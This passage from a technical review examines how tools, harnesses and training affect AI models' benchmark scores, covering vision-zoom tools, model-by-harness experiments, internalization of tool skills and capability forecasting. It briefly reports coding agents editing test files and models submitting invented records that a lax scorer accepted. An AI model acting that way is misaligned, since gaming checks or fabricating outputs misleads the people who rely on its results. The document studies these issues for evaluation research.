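| Qwen3-VL | 0.681 | 0.678 |

The models appear to have started at about 0.48 and 0.53, so each gained roughly 15 points whether or not it had practised with the tool. The improvement in their own abilities came from the rest of the training. Practice with the tool did affect how Qwen2.5-VL used it, since the version trained without the tool almost never called it when it was available. (A later section discusses training that lets a model do without a visual tool.)

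Qwen2.5-VL called the tool more often when it was given a small extra reward for correct answers that included a tool call. This increased both its call gain and its call harm, because it made some of the extra calls on questions it could already solve.

### The cost of showing the tool

Ma and colleagues also ran a test in which the prompt describes the tool but the model isn't allowed to use it. The scores appear to come from the models before training.

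| | No tool | Tool described but forbidden | Tool available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 48.4% | 42.6% | 42.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 53.0% | 40.0% | 61.2% |

The description alone seems to explain Qwen2.5-VL's negative tool gap, since its score was almost the same whether or not it could use the tool. Qwen3-VL lost 13 points when the tool was forbidden, but most of that loss probably came from the ban, since the no-call harm was only about one point when the model was free to call the tool. A model that has learned to zoom in may rely on doing so and have no alternative when it can't, like the models with the dummy calculator.

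The choice of baseline matters here too. Tool use adds 21.2 points to Qwen3-VL's score compared with forbidding the tool, but only 8.2 compared with not providing one. Ma and colleagues use the second baseline because forbidding the tool lowers the score, and the first baseline would count recovering that loss as part of the tool's benefit.

Those 8.2 points seem to come from real help by the tool. Two doctoral students and Gemini 3 Pro independently judged the questions that the trained Qwen3-VL solved only after calling the tool, and they agreed in 93% of cases that the tool had helped in a way that made sense to a person. The figure for Qwen2.5-VL was 63%. If the harness had shrunk the image to fit the model's input, such a crop supplies information by restoring lost detail. If the model already had the detail, the crop only directs its attention, which is elicitation.

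The study covers only one tool and two small models. It measures how well those models used the tool, and better use might have helped them far more. On three of the benchmarks, Qwen2.5-VL failed 370 questions without the tool before training, and failed them both with and without it after training. With the tool available, the trained model didn't call it on 271 of these questions. Ma and colleagues examined 100 of those and judged that the model should have zoomed in for 82. It called the tool on the other 99 questions, but cropped the wrong area in 52. In another 37, the crop contained enough evidence but the model still answered incorrectly. Testing the model with a tool that always returned the right crop, like Zhang and colleagues' calculator that always returned the right answer, would show how many of these failures better cropping could fix.

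## Coding, science and medical agents: crossing models with harnesses

Most of the comparisons so far gave one model a tool or took it away. An agent that writes software or searches medical records works inside a harness, which combines many tools with rules for retrying, summarizing and stopping. Developers often change the model and the harness together, and if the score then rises, nobody can tell which change was responsible. Researchers can avoid this problem with a factorial experiment, in which they run every model in every harness on the same tasks. They can then measure the effect of changing either the model or the harness while holding the other fixed.

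### Dividing a joint gain

In an invented example, two models each run in two harnesses.

| | Basic harness | Better harness |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 10% | 25% |
| Better model | 30% | 65% |

Upgrading both the model and the harness adds 55 points, but the harness's share depends on which is upgraded first. Upgrading the harness first adds 15 points, and upgrading the model then adds another 40. In the opposite order, the model adds 20 points and the harness adds 35.

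The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain, averages each part's contribution over all possible orders of adding the parts. Here it gives the harness 25 points and the model 30.

The separate gains of 15 and 20 points add up to 35, so the other 20 of the 55 points, called the *interaction*, appear only when both parts change. The Shapley value splits the interaction equally by convention, which doesn't show where the points came from, so reports should also give the interaction itself. In BrowseComp's two-by-two comparison, for example, the interaction was far larger than either separate gain.

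Some real grids are nearly additive. *Don't Regenerate, Debug* (2026) crosses two models with two methods for repairing programs that run on accelerator chips. The paper's own method, Debug-Agent, beat the other by 22.2 points with a Qwen model and by 18.5 with a Kimi model. The interaction of −3.7 points is small compared with the average advantage of about 20, so the method's value hardly depends on which of the two models is used.

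### Coding agents

SWE-bench Pro tests whether agents can make changes to real software projects. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a leaderboard on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. That 9.5-point difference is almost twice the 4.9-point spread among the six leading models in the standard harness. The figures come from Morph, which sells tools for coding agents, not from a controlled experiment.

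They also cite the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs the same models in several harnesses. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, an older test of the same kind, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-Agent, a harness built for repairing code, and 34% in a general-purpose harness. GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. The two models depend equally on the harness if the loss is measured in percentage points, since both lost 34. GPT-5 depends on it more if the loss is measured as a share of the original score, since its score fell by about three quarters and Claude's by half.

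Zhang, Xu and colleagues then ran their own factorial experiment on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, with two runs per task. Their minimal harness had no summaries or retries. The improved harness selected relevant context and retried failed tool calls. The full harness also checked the agent's work, detected loops and could return to an earlier state.

| | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
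| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

They compared the two influences by variance (the average squared distance from the mean), which was 7.8 times as large between harnesses as between models. Their scores imply that the harness accounts for about 88% of the variation in the table and the model for about 3%. The rest is a mix of chance and interaction between the two.

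This result partly reflects the choice of models and harnesses. Zhang, Xu and colleagues picked three models that were close together on a coding leaderboard, and designed the harnesses to range from minimal to full. They say their claim covers only models of comparable strength. They also count six reversals in the ranking of two models across nine comparisons, but some of these depend on very small differences. Kimi's lead over GPT-5.4 in the improved harness, for example, is one success in 200 attempts.

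The gains are large enough to take seriously, and they look mostly elicited. According to the run logs, the improved harness reduced disruptions to the agent's work without adding to the model's knowledge, and most of the further gain came from checking and recovery.

### A science study with the opposite result

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*. They built Corral, a set of simulated laboratories and other scientific environments in eight domains. They tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B in two harnesses, with more than 25,000 runs in total.

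The study first estimated each model's knowledge and reasoning ability in each domain from separate test questions. A statistical model then predicted success from these estimates, the harness and the type of task. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variance that the statistical model explained, the domain and breadth of the task for 30.1%, and the harness for 1.5%.

The two harnesses had the same tools and differed mainly in how the model reasoned and wrote its calls. One used ReAct, which alternates written reasoning with actions, and the other used structured tool calls. The models, by contrast, ranged from one released in 2024 to a much stronger one from late 2025. The 1.5% is therefore good evidence that the choice between these two formats mattered little, but weak evidence for the paper's broader claim that better harnesses can't repair the agents' reasoning.

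In a more direct test of elicitation, they inserted steps from earlier runs into an agent's history before it started. One or two steps from a successful run raised the success rate when the task was to predict properties with machine learning. When agents had to identify a molecule from its spectra or identify the ions in a sample, inserted steps helped only if they covered nearly the whole solution. The models probably lacked the capability in these harder domains, because a short hint could have elicited a skill they had, whereas a nearly complete solution supplies most of the work.

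### Medical agents

The most balanced of these experiments, *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026), ran five open models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each. The tasks involved doing clinical calculations, searching long patient histories, working with clinical data, and using hospital websites. On average across the four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variance in scores, the harness for 12%, their interaction for 12%, and differences between repeated runs for 18%.

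Much of the harness effect came from whether the agent gave an answer at all. For calculations and patient histories, Wang and colleagues compared the five harnesses on questions that the same model had answered in all of them. In eight of the ten combinations of model and task type, scores on these questions differed by only 2 to 6 points between harnesses, while the share of questions answered differed by up to 54 points. With one model, the ZeroClaw harness reached the one-hour limit in 50 of 96 calculation runs. The better harnesses therefore seem to let models finish work they could already do. This comparison may understate differences in quality, though, because questions answered in every harness are probably easier than the rest.

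Wang and colleagues built a harness with three features they could switch off separately, to find out which parts of a harness matter. One summarized old messages (compaction), one kept the model's plan in view, and one listed all the tools instead of making the model search for them. The features' effects on the hospital-website tasks differed greatly between two models.

| | Qwen3.6-35B | GPT-OSS-120B |
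|---|---|---|
| Score with all three features | 44% | 18% |
| Change without summaries | −39 | −17 |
| Change without the plan | 0 | −18 |
| Change without the tool list | 0 | −15 |

Without summaries, Qwen ran out of context in 67 of 72 runs. The plan made no difference to Qwen's score, but GPT-OSS made far fewer moves without it. Like a notes file, the plan elicits this part of GPT-OSS's score.

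GPT-OSS's losses from removing each feature separately add up to 50 points, although its full score was only 18. It apparently needed all three features at once, so removing any one of them eliminated nearly all of its score. If every incomplete version scored zero, each feature's Shapley value would be 6 points. Checking this would require testing all eight combinations, or 1,024 with ten features. Most studies therefore remove one feature at a time, even though the resulting losses can't be read as shares of the score. The losses for GPT-OSS also varied considerably between runs.

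### Why the shares disagree

The share of variance attributed to models or harnesses depends on which ones the researchers compare. Suppose a better harness always adds 10 points. If the two models in the experiment differ by 2 points, the harness accounts for 96% of the variance. If they differ by 40 points, the harness still adds 10 points but accounts for only 6%, because variance is calculated from squared differences.

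Wang and colleagues' data show the same effect. Across all five models, the variance between harnesses on the patient-history tasks was 0.64 times the variance between models. Across only the three main models, the ratio was 1.45, so the harness became the larger influence although no score had changed. The coding and science studies are therefore compatible, because one varied the harnesses much more than the models and the other did the reverse.

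An average can also hide effects that differ between tests. A harness that raises one score by 10 points and lowers another by 10 has an average effect of zero. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which measured models' safety rather than their capability, found a negligible average effect of the harness over about 60,000 results, but the interaction between harness and benchmark was 3.2 times as large.

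The gain in points for each model is more useful for judging elicitation than a percentage of variance. It shows how much a given change of harness affected a given model's score, and it stays the same when researchers add another model to the experiment.

### Three levels of harness help

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, varied how much of the work the harness did. In their benchmark, an agent has to download trade records from an unreliable service, retry failed requests, remove duplicates and summary rows, and submit the result. They defined three levels:

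- At L0, the harness does all of this, and the model only fills in a few fields.
- At L1, the harness downloads the pages and writes the final file, and the model decides whether to retry or skip a failed request.
- At L2, the model makes all the decisions and writes out the records itself.

At L0, Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5 out of 100 on the published leaderboard. A script without any language model scored 96.8, so the harness supplied almost the entire result. At L2, average scores ranged from 0.974 out of 1 for Claude Fable 5 to zero for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-7B.

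The original scoring rule also hid differences between models. It checked the form of a submission but not whether the records were correct, so invented records scored as well as real ones. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues therefore tested seven models on a task with duplicate records, at both harness levels and under both the old scoring rule and a correct one. At L0, all seven tied under both rules. At L2 with correct scoring, four models scored 1, GPT-4o scored 0.4, and two scored 0.

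On this task, the L0 harness added nothing to Fable 5's score and 100 points to Llama's. The interaction is negative, unlike in the invented example, because the harness did work that the stronger model could already do without it. A harness that only elicits capability should most help the model with the most unused competence, whether that model is strong or weak. But a score can't exceed 100%, so a negative interaction may also mean only that the stronger model already had the maximum score.

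L2 doesn't isolate a model's judgment either. Llama retrieved about 83% of the records at L1 but submitted an empty file at L2, so its score of zero partly reflects trouble with writing out a long list. L1 would have separated this trouble from poor judgment if the models had made different choices, but the models never chose to skip a request in 120 runs.

### Ready-made tools that lower scores

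More help from the harness can also lower a score. *The Tool Illusion* (2026) tested agents that use websites, with and without tools that another model had written in advance. In one framework, GPT-5 scored 47.4% without these tools, 37.7% with a set written by GPT-4o, and 39.5% with a set written by GPT-5-mini. The published percentages fit a test of 114 tasks, which would make the larger drop 11 tasks, so its exact size is uncertain.

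The much weaker GPT-5-nano improved with the same tools, rising from 17.5% to 24.6% with GPT-4o's set. The paper concludes that such tools help consistently only when the model using them is clearly weaker than the model that wrote them. This suggests that the tools supplied GPT-5-nano with skills from a stronger model, while GPT-5 did better with its own methods.

Weaker models don't always benefit, however. In *BIM Information Extraction Through LLM-based Adaptive Exploration* (2026), agents answered questions about digital models of buildings. The researchers' specialized tools left GLM 4.7's score almost unchanged but lowered the weaker GLM 4.5 Air's from 25.7% to 15.4%. The weaker model kept calling the tools without making progress until it ran out of allowed steps.

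A harness can also cause problems by lacking tools that a model has learned to expect. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) removed the ready-made tools for reading, searching and editing files and left only a shell. One model kept calling tools it knew from training but no longer had. On Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, 66% of its runs ended after such calls. A model may therefore score low in an unfamiliar harness because it habitually makes the wrong calls, even if it could do the task with the right ones.

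### Do stronger models depend less on the harness?

On SWE-bench Verified, the choice of harness seems to matter less for newer models. In published scores collected from many sources by Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) in their survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the harness, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged from 73.2% to 77.6% in public harnesses. But the lowest Opus score is from Opus 4 and the others are from Opus 4.5, and the harnesses and reasoning settings also differed.

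On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the gap between harnesses does not narrow for stronger models. GPT-5 scored from 33.9% to 49.6% depending on the harness, the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 from 58.0% to 76.4%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 59.4% to 80.2%. Gemini failed about half as often with its best harness as with its worst. These scores are leaderboard entries, not results from a controlled experiment, and a model that more teams try will tend to show a wider range. Still, they are good evidence that strong models can depend heavily on their harness when a task requires many steps.

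A narrower spread wouldn't settle whether the harness had elicited or supplied capability. A harness might elicit capability by reminding a model to check its work, or supply it by using a program to keep track of a long list. A model that learned to do either task unaided would benefit less from the harness.

The kinds of failure that a harness repairs are more informative. In *One Recipe, Many Harnesses*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had agents study their own failed runs and improve their harnesses, across three models and eight programming languages. Many of the repaired failures came from poor working habits, such as editing test files, submitting code that didn't compile, or not running the relevant test. Among the types of failure they could detect, Yang and colleagues found no repair that the model could not have produced without the new harness, which suggests that the gains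 were elicited.

GPT-5-mini, the weakest of the three models, gained almost nothing. It rarely made these mistakes and more often failed to find the faulty code or to write a correct fix, so there may have been little for a harness to elicit. But each model designed its own harness, and GPT-5-mini may have designed a poor one. Running GPT-5-mini in the harnesses that the other two models designed would separate these explanations.

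## Training with a tool and then taking it away

Most of the comparisons so far kept a model's weights fixed and changed its tools or its harness. Training changes the weights, and it can teach a model to do alone what it previously needed a tool to do. Researchers call this *internalization*. In Salomon and colleagues' terms, it is an effect *of* a tool rather than an effect *with* one.

### Multiplication with the working removed

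The simplest case removes a model's written working instead of a tool. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, taught multiplication to GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model with 117 million parameters. The model first learned to write the partial products before the answer. For 12 times 34, for example, it would write 48 and 360, then 408. The researchers then kept training the model while deleting the working from the training examples a few tokens at a time, until the examples contained only the question and the answer.

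| Digits in each number | Trained on answers only | Working gradually removed | Working written out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 29% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 1% | 95% | 100% |
| 7 | 0% | 95% | 100% |
| 9 | 0% | 99% | 100% |

The written steps for multiplying two nine-digit numbers take 246 tokens, and the model in the middle column writes none of them. Multiplication belongs to TC⁰, so in theory a fixed number of layers is enough, but training on answers alone never taught the model the method. Deng, Choi and Shieber point out that written steps show the model which intermediate values to compute during training and store those values during use. Up to nine digits, GPT-2 Small needed the steps only during training.

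Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, examined the inside of a model trained this way. The model computes products of pairs of digits, keeps them in its internal signals and retrieves them for later digits. They also taught a model to multiply by training it to predict the running sum internally, which supports the view that the instruction is what matters.

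The method has limits. GPT-2 Small still had to write out some of the steps when multiplying 11-digit numbers. On GSM8K's word problems, Mistral 7B scored 38% when trained on answers only, 51% after gradual removal of the written reasoning, and 68% with the reasoning written out. Another small model, Phi-3, gained only three points from gradual removal. The models learned to do less of the reasoning without writing it out on word problems, perhaps because each problem needs its own plan, while long multiplication always follows the same steps.

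### Is the evidence still in the picture?

A calculator adds no information to a multiplication problem, but an image tool may add some. Preprocessing often shrinks an image to fit a fixed pixel limit, so the model works from a reduced copy. A tool with access to the original may be able to read a street sign that is only a smudge in that copy. In *Tool-to-Self*, Cui, Dong and colleagues (2026) call a gain from a tool *computation-bound* if the evidence is still in the model's input, and *information-bound* if it isn't.

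They sort questions with a probe:

1. They collect questions that the model gets wrong alone but right when it receives the tool's output.
2. They shrink each image exactly as the model's preprocessing does and enlarge it again, which doesn't bring back lost detail.
3. They run the tool on this degraded copy and give the model the new output.
4. If the model still answers correctly, the question is computation-bound. Otherwise, it is information-bound.

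Let I be the image, Φ the shrinking, U the enlarging and T the tool. A question is computation-bound if the model answers it correctly when given T(U(Φ(I))). This classification depends somewhat on the tool, since a text reader built for sharp letters may fail on blurred letters that a model could learn to read.

Cui and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train the same model on the same questions, with tools in four runs and without them in four others. The tool gap of the model trained with tools peaked at 6.4 points and then fell to 3.6, which suggested that the model was learning to do some of the tools' work itself. They counted a question as absorbed if the model trained with tools could now solve it without them and the model trained without tools still failed it. The absorbed share reached about 19% of the computation-bound questions and then fell to 14%, but stayed near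 2% for information-bound questions. When the researchers raised the resolution of the information-bound images, the model absorbed nearly as many of those questions as of the computation-bound ones.

The 14% probably overstates the absorption, because it counts only the questions that the model trained with tools could solve and the model trained without them could not. Any two separately trained models solve somewhat different questions, so the reverse count might be almost as high. The 2% can't be used to estimate this background difference, since two models that can't see the evidence will both fail and so rarely differ. The doubt matters because Ma and colleagues' crop-and-zoom control found no overall benefit from practising with the tool. Still, the resolution result shows that the obstacle was in the model's input and not in the questions.

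### Withdrawing the tools by degrees

Ordinary tool training rewards only the final answer, so it puts no pressure on the model to retain what it learns from a tool. The Tool-to-Self method adds that pressure. Cui and colleagues applied it to Qwen2.5-VL-7B with three tools, one each for reading text, turning charts into tables, and locating objects.

1. **Repairable examples.** They keep the questions that the tool's output corrects, and raise the resolution of information-bound images until the probe sorts them as computation-bound. They discard the questions for which this fails.
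2. **Predicted outputs.** A much larger model, with 235 billion parameters, arranges these examples into worked solutions with tool calls. The smaller model learns from them, and it also learns to predict what the tool returned, which tool training normally leaves out.
3. **Gradual withdrawal.** During reinforcement learning, the harness runs each requested tool only with a certain probability, which falls from one to zero over the first 500 of 600 steps. When the tool doesn't run, the model has to write the output itself and continue from there. The real tool runs out of its sight, and the model earns a reward for matching it.
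4. **Self-distillation.** A copy of the same model sees the real output, and the training pushes the model without it towards the copy's word choices, provided that the copy reaches the right answer.

The table gives some of the scores. Only the last column involves working tools, and it shows the best of five models that use them.

| Test | Before training | Reinforcement learning without tools | Tool-to-Self | Best model with tools |
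|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCRBench (reading text) | 69.7% | 75.1% | 81.2% | 88.2% |
| V* (small details) | 78.5% | 73.3% | 85.2% | 88.2% |
| ChartQA | 84.5% | 85.3% | 86.9% | 85.5% |
| MathVision | 22.7% | 23.7% | 28.9% | 28.9% |
| GQA (everyday scenes) | 51.5% | 53.7% | 58.0% | 55.2% |

On average, Tool-to-Self scored 74.3% and reinforcement learning without tools scored 70.8%. The models with tools still lead on OCRBench and V*, where the tools may have access to detail lost in the model's copy of the image. The ChartQA comparison is doubtful because Cui and colleagues measured 72.2% for DeepEyesV2, while Guo and colleagues measured 88.1%, which would put DeepEyesV2 ahead of Tool-to-Self.

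By the earlier count, the model absorbed 42% of the computation-bound questions. A variant that kept the tools but penalized calls to them absorbed 13%. Chance differences between models also contribute to that 13%, so they can't explain most of the 42%. Removing the tools all at once at step 250 gave 27%, and gradual removal also worked better in the multiplication experiments.

However, much of the improvement in scores doesn't depend on withdrawing the tools gradually. A model trained only by distillation from the same tools' outputs averaged 73.0%, 2.2 points higher than reinforcement learning without tools. Tool-to-Self beat that baseline by 3.5 points.

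### A test of acquisition

Cui and colleagues claim that the model acquired new capability and didn't merely get better at using what it had. As evidence, they compared its pass@k with that of the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on three of their 13 benchmarks. The trained model was still ahead after 256 attempts, and on MathVision its lead grew.

This counts against the idea that training only made existing successes more frequent, but it doesn't show that the new successes came from the tools. The 235-billion-parameter model wrote the solutions for the first round of training, and imitating a stronger model can teach new skills with or without tools. The natural control was the model that had the same first round and then reinforcement learning without tools, which Cui and colleagues had trained but left out of this test.

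One of the three benchmarks, MME, consists of yes-or-no questions. A model that varies its answers at all will get nearly every question right at least once in 256 attempts, so the untrained model must almost always give the wrong answer to the questions it still fails. Correcting a consistent wrong answer may not require any new capability. A better test would give the trained control and the Tool-to-Self model 256 attempts each at open-ended, computation-bound questions.

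### Spatial tools, with and without

In *SpatialCLI*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to teach a model both to use tools and to do without them. The four tools locate objects, trace their outlines, estimate their distance from the camera, and estimate which way an object faces or how the camera moved. To find the farthest teddy bear in a photograph, for example, a model can outline all the bears, get the distance to each, and locate the farthest.

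They first trained Qwen3-VL-8B to use the tools, through worked examples and then reinforcement learning. Next they collected about 42,000 of its successful attempts, and a model with 397 billion parameters rewrote each one as a description in words. A returned distance of 2.41 meters, for instance, became an observation about the picture. The smaller model then trained on the rewritten attempts, which contain no tool calls, together with the originals, so that it wouldn't forget how to use the tools. These are its scores on the paper's own benchmark:

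| Stage | Without tools | With tools | Tool gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 35.3% | 66.5% | 31.2 |
| After training to use the tools | 40.1% | 91.3% | 51.2 |
| After internalization | 72.7% | 91.3% | 18.6 |

Learning to use the tools barely changed what the model could do alone, and Cui and colleagues likewise found little absorption in ordinary tool training. Training on the rewritten attempts then added more than 30 points. Reinforcement learning without tools and fine-tuning on final answers instead of the rewritten attempts each reached only 52.7%. The model therefore seems to have learned something from the tools' observations that it didn't learn from answers, although the large model that rewrote the attempts could see the images and may have added some skill of its own.

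Zhou and colleagues also had the model write out what each tool would return. On a scale where 100 is an exact match, the accuracy of these predictions rose from 45.6 to 61.6 during internalization, a modest gain compared with the rise in the model's score on the questions. The questions often need less precision than the tools provide. A distance that is wrong by half earns about 61 on this scale, but a model that makes such errors can still tell which bear is farthest if it misjudges all the distances in the same way.

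How far the skill carries over is less certain. The training pool included questions from the training sets of MindCube and two robot-planning tests. Tool-free scores rose by an average of 37 points on those three tests (from 29.3% to 73.8% on MindCube) and by 9 on three tests with no counterpart in the pool. The paper's own benchmark also favors the tools, because Zhou and colleagues built its questions and answers from the outputs of specialist vision models like the ones behind the tools. They kept only questions on which people, working independently, agreed with those answers.

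### Predicting what an interpreter would return

The same approach works for code. In *CWM* (short for Code World Model), Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on records of Python programs as they ran. Each record lists the lines in the order Python executed them, with the values of the variables after each line. The records came from more than 120 million functions. An earlier paper from Meta and the University of Edinburgh, *What I cannot execute, I do not understand* (Armengol-Estapé, Carbonneaux and colleagues, 2025), used such training to reach about 80% on CruxEval, a test of predicting what short functions return.

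Meta's team trained smaller models with and without the records to isolate their effect. The records raised the score on CruxEval from 44.6% to 73.9% but barely changed the score on SWE-bench Verified, the test of repairing software, which stayed at about 18%. Agents in that test can run the real code, so learning to imitate the interpreter may not have helped them much.

The full model learned to simulate the interpreter, but it relies on writing out the steps. It correctly predicted 87.7% of the results when it traced every line, but only 58.1% when it had to state the return value immediately. Tracing took about 500 tokens, compared with nearly 1,200 for ordinary reasoning, though reasoning was more accurate, at 94.3%. *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026) continues this line of work.

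Rahmani (2026), in *Debugging code world models*, looked for the limits of CWM's imitation. On HumanEval, another set of short programs, nearly half of its failures came from running out of its 8,000 tokens before the trace ended. When five simple functions were nested inside one another, CWM always got the result right for numbers, lists and other types of data, but was right only 25% of the time for strings of text. Rahmani attributes this to the model reading tokens instead of letters, since the same letters can belong to different tokens depending on their neighbors.

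In another test, CWM had to follow five variables while a program repeatedly rearranged their values. Its accuracy collapsed beyond 64 steps. Most of the errors began when it miscopied the next line of the program. When Rahmani inserted the correct line at each step, CWM was right 90% of the time after 128 steps, which implies about one mistake in 1,200 steps. Even at that rate, a model would complete the two thousand operations of a SHA-256 hash without a mistake only about one time in five, and those operations are harder than rearranging five values.

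### The line between elicited and supplied moves

GPT-2 Small trained on answers alone needs a calculator to multiply nine-digit numbers, so the calculator supplies that capability. For the copy trained by gradual removal, the calculator adds one percentage point. The two copies differ only in their weights, with the same architecture and equally short answers. The SpatialCLI model scores 91.3% with tools both before and after internalization, but far less of that score depends on the tools afterwards. Whether a tool elicits or supplies a capability therefore depends on the model, when it is tested, and the budget it is given. A model can also become more dependent on a tool, as Cheng and colleagues' student did when it lost much of its ability to reason without Python.

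Some of what tools provide, such as fresh information, will stay outside the weights however good the training is. A model can learn how to search, even with a simulated search engine, but it can't learn in advance what a new page will contain. Raising an image's resolution gives the model missing information through its input instead of through a tool, so that information still comes from outside the weights.

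Long exact computation is another, if the token budget is fixed. CWM's traces of short functions take about 23 tokens per executed line, so its 131,000-token context window holds fewer than 6,000 lines. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues saved space by having the model overwrite one record of the variables instead of adding to a growing list, and worked with runs of up to 14,000 steps. But the model still has to produce every step, so it can't complete long loops like Lin and Xu's unless it finds a shortcut.

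Training also cannot replace a tool's actions. CWM also trained on three million records of agents working on software, and it learned to predict how the computer would respond to many of their commands. It can predict that a file will change or that a test will pass, but the prediction doesn't change the file or run the test. An agent that relies on such predictions also loses a way to catch its mistakes, because a real test can fail when the model predicts it will pass.

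## Forecasting from scores obtained with tools

Forecasters often plot the scores of successive models on a test and extend the line. If the models had tools, the scores combine the models' contribution with the tools', and the two may grow at different rates. For example, a model may get better at deciding what to calculate for years, while a calculator that always gives the right answer can't improve.

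### Three invented series

Suppose each task consists of making a plan and carrying it out. A model makes a correct plan for a share P of the tasks and carries out a correct plan without mistakes with probability E. Its score without a tool is P × E. A tool that carries out every plan perfectly raises the score to P, so the tool gap is P × (1 − E).

The table gives invented scores for three generations of models, with the same tool in every generation. In the top row, the tool needs no plan from the model.

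| Case | With the tool | Without the tool | Tool gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool does the whole task | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 |
| The models plan better | 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 |
| The models absorb the skill | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 | 0.6, 0.4, 0 |

In the middle row, each model carries out half of its correct plans properly. The tool gap doubles only because the models plan better, while the tool does the same thing throughout. The score with the tool is always twice the score without it, so the gap doesn't grow when measured as a ratio.

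In the bottom row, planning stays at 0.8 while E rises from 0.25 to 0.5 to 1. The score without the tool doubles with each generation, but the score with the tool doesn't change. Someone who extrapolated from the scores without the tool would predict rapid progress in a product that includes it, but users would notice no improvement.

A flat score with the tool is consistent with both the top and bottom rows, and only the tool-free score distinguishes them. A constant gap between the two scores is also ambiguous, because it could come from models that always plan 70% of the tasks correctly but can't carry out any of the plans without the tool. A tool-only baseline would distinguish that case from the top row, where the tool scores 0.7 without a model.

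The gap can grow whether the tool supplies the execution or elicits it. If the models could carry out their plans but lost their place half the time, and the tool were a file for notes, the numbers in the middle row would be the same. A closing gap doesn't prove that the models absorbed the skill, because it can have the other causes described for the Python scores.

If the tool, harness, budget and test all stay the same, it is fairly safe to infer that a lasting rise in the score comes from the models, even if the tool performs most of the task. The trend doesn't establish this if the tool changes too.

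### Measuring tools in units of training compute

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed a way to compare the benefit of a tool with the benefit of more training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. The *compute-equivalent gain* of a tool is the factor by which developers would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without it. If a model trained with compute C reaches a score with the tool that would require compute C′ without it, the gain is C′/C.

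Davidson and colleagues used published results, rather than running experiments, to estimate how much extra training compute a tool is worth. They looked for cases where a small model with a tool beat a larger one without it, which usually gives a lower bound on the gain. Toolformer, for example, was a model with about 6.7 billion parameters that could use a calculator, a calendar, a search engine, a question-answering system and a translator. It beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain was more than 20. On another set of questions the gain was more than 7. There was no significant gain on translation, although Toolformer had a translator.

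Looking up similar text while predicting the next word gave equally uneven results. The gain was more than 43 on a collection of Wikipedia articles, between 8 and 17 on ordinary web pages, and close to zero on two other tests.

If training compute doubles every nine months, it takes a little over three years to grow by a factor of 20. A tool that improves a model's score as much as 20 times more training compute would therefore bring a result forward by about three years. Developers could teach a model to use such a tool for about 0.1% of the cost of its original training.

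These estimates are now mainly of historical interest, and some don't isolate the tool. Toolformer and GPT-3 learned from different text, which may explain part of the factor of 20. For WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that could browse the web, Davidson and colleagues give a gain of about 13. That figure compares the benefit of more browsing demonstrations with that of a larger model, so it doesn't measure what the browser added.

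The measure also fails where a tool most clearly supplies a capability. A model that only writes text can't synthesize a chemical, however much compute goes into training it, so there is no C′ to put in the formula. Davidson and colleagues therefore give no figure for many of the agents that can do entirely new tasks.

They also leave open how the gain changes as models grow, which is what a forecaster most needs to know. If the gain from a tool is always a factor of 20, the tool shifts the trend upward once without changing its slope. They note that many enhancements start to work only when a model is large enough, so the factor is probably not constant.

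### A forecast with a simple harness and with the best ones

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) makes separate forecasts for agents in a simple harness ("low-elicitation") and for the best public systems ("high-elicitation"). The simple harness gave each model a command shell, a Python shell and a file editor, and allowed 50 messages per task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in this harness, and 62.2% in the best public harness known to use the same model.

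The forecasts have two steps. The first fits a straight line to the Elo ratings of the leading models over time. An Elo rating summarizes how often people prefer a model's replies to those of other models, in this case on a public website called Chatbot Arena. The second fits an S-shaped curve that turns a rating into a benchmark score:

rating = c × (release date) + d

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × rating + b))

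Pimpale and colleagues fitted the curve only to scores from their own harness for the low forecast, and added scores from public leaderboards for the high forecast. They had tested the method on older, mostly tool-free benchmarks, where it predicted the leading models' scores with a typical error of 9.5 points, compared with 12.5 points when predicting scores directly from release dates.

They forecast results on three benchmarks. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, they expected scores of 55% with the simple harness and 66% with the best ones by January 2026. On RE-Bench, which tests machine-learning research, they expected agents to match human experts around December 2026, but their 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033. The SWE-bench Verified forecast is the easiest to check, because later models have scores with both kinds of harness.

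| SWE-bench Verified | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
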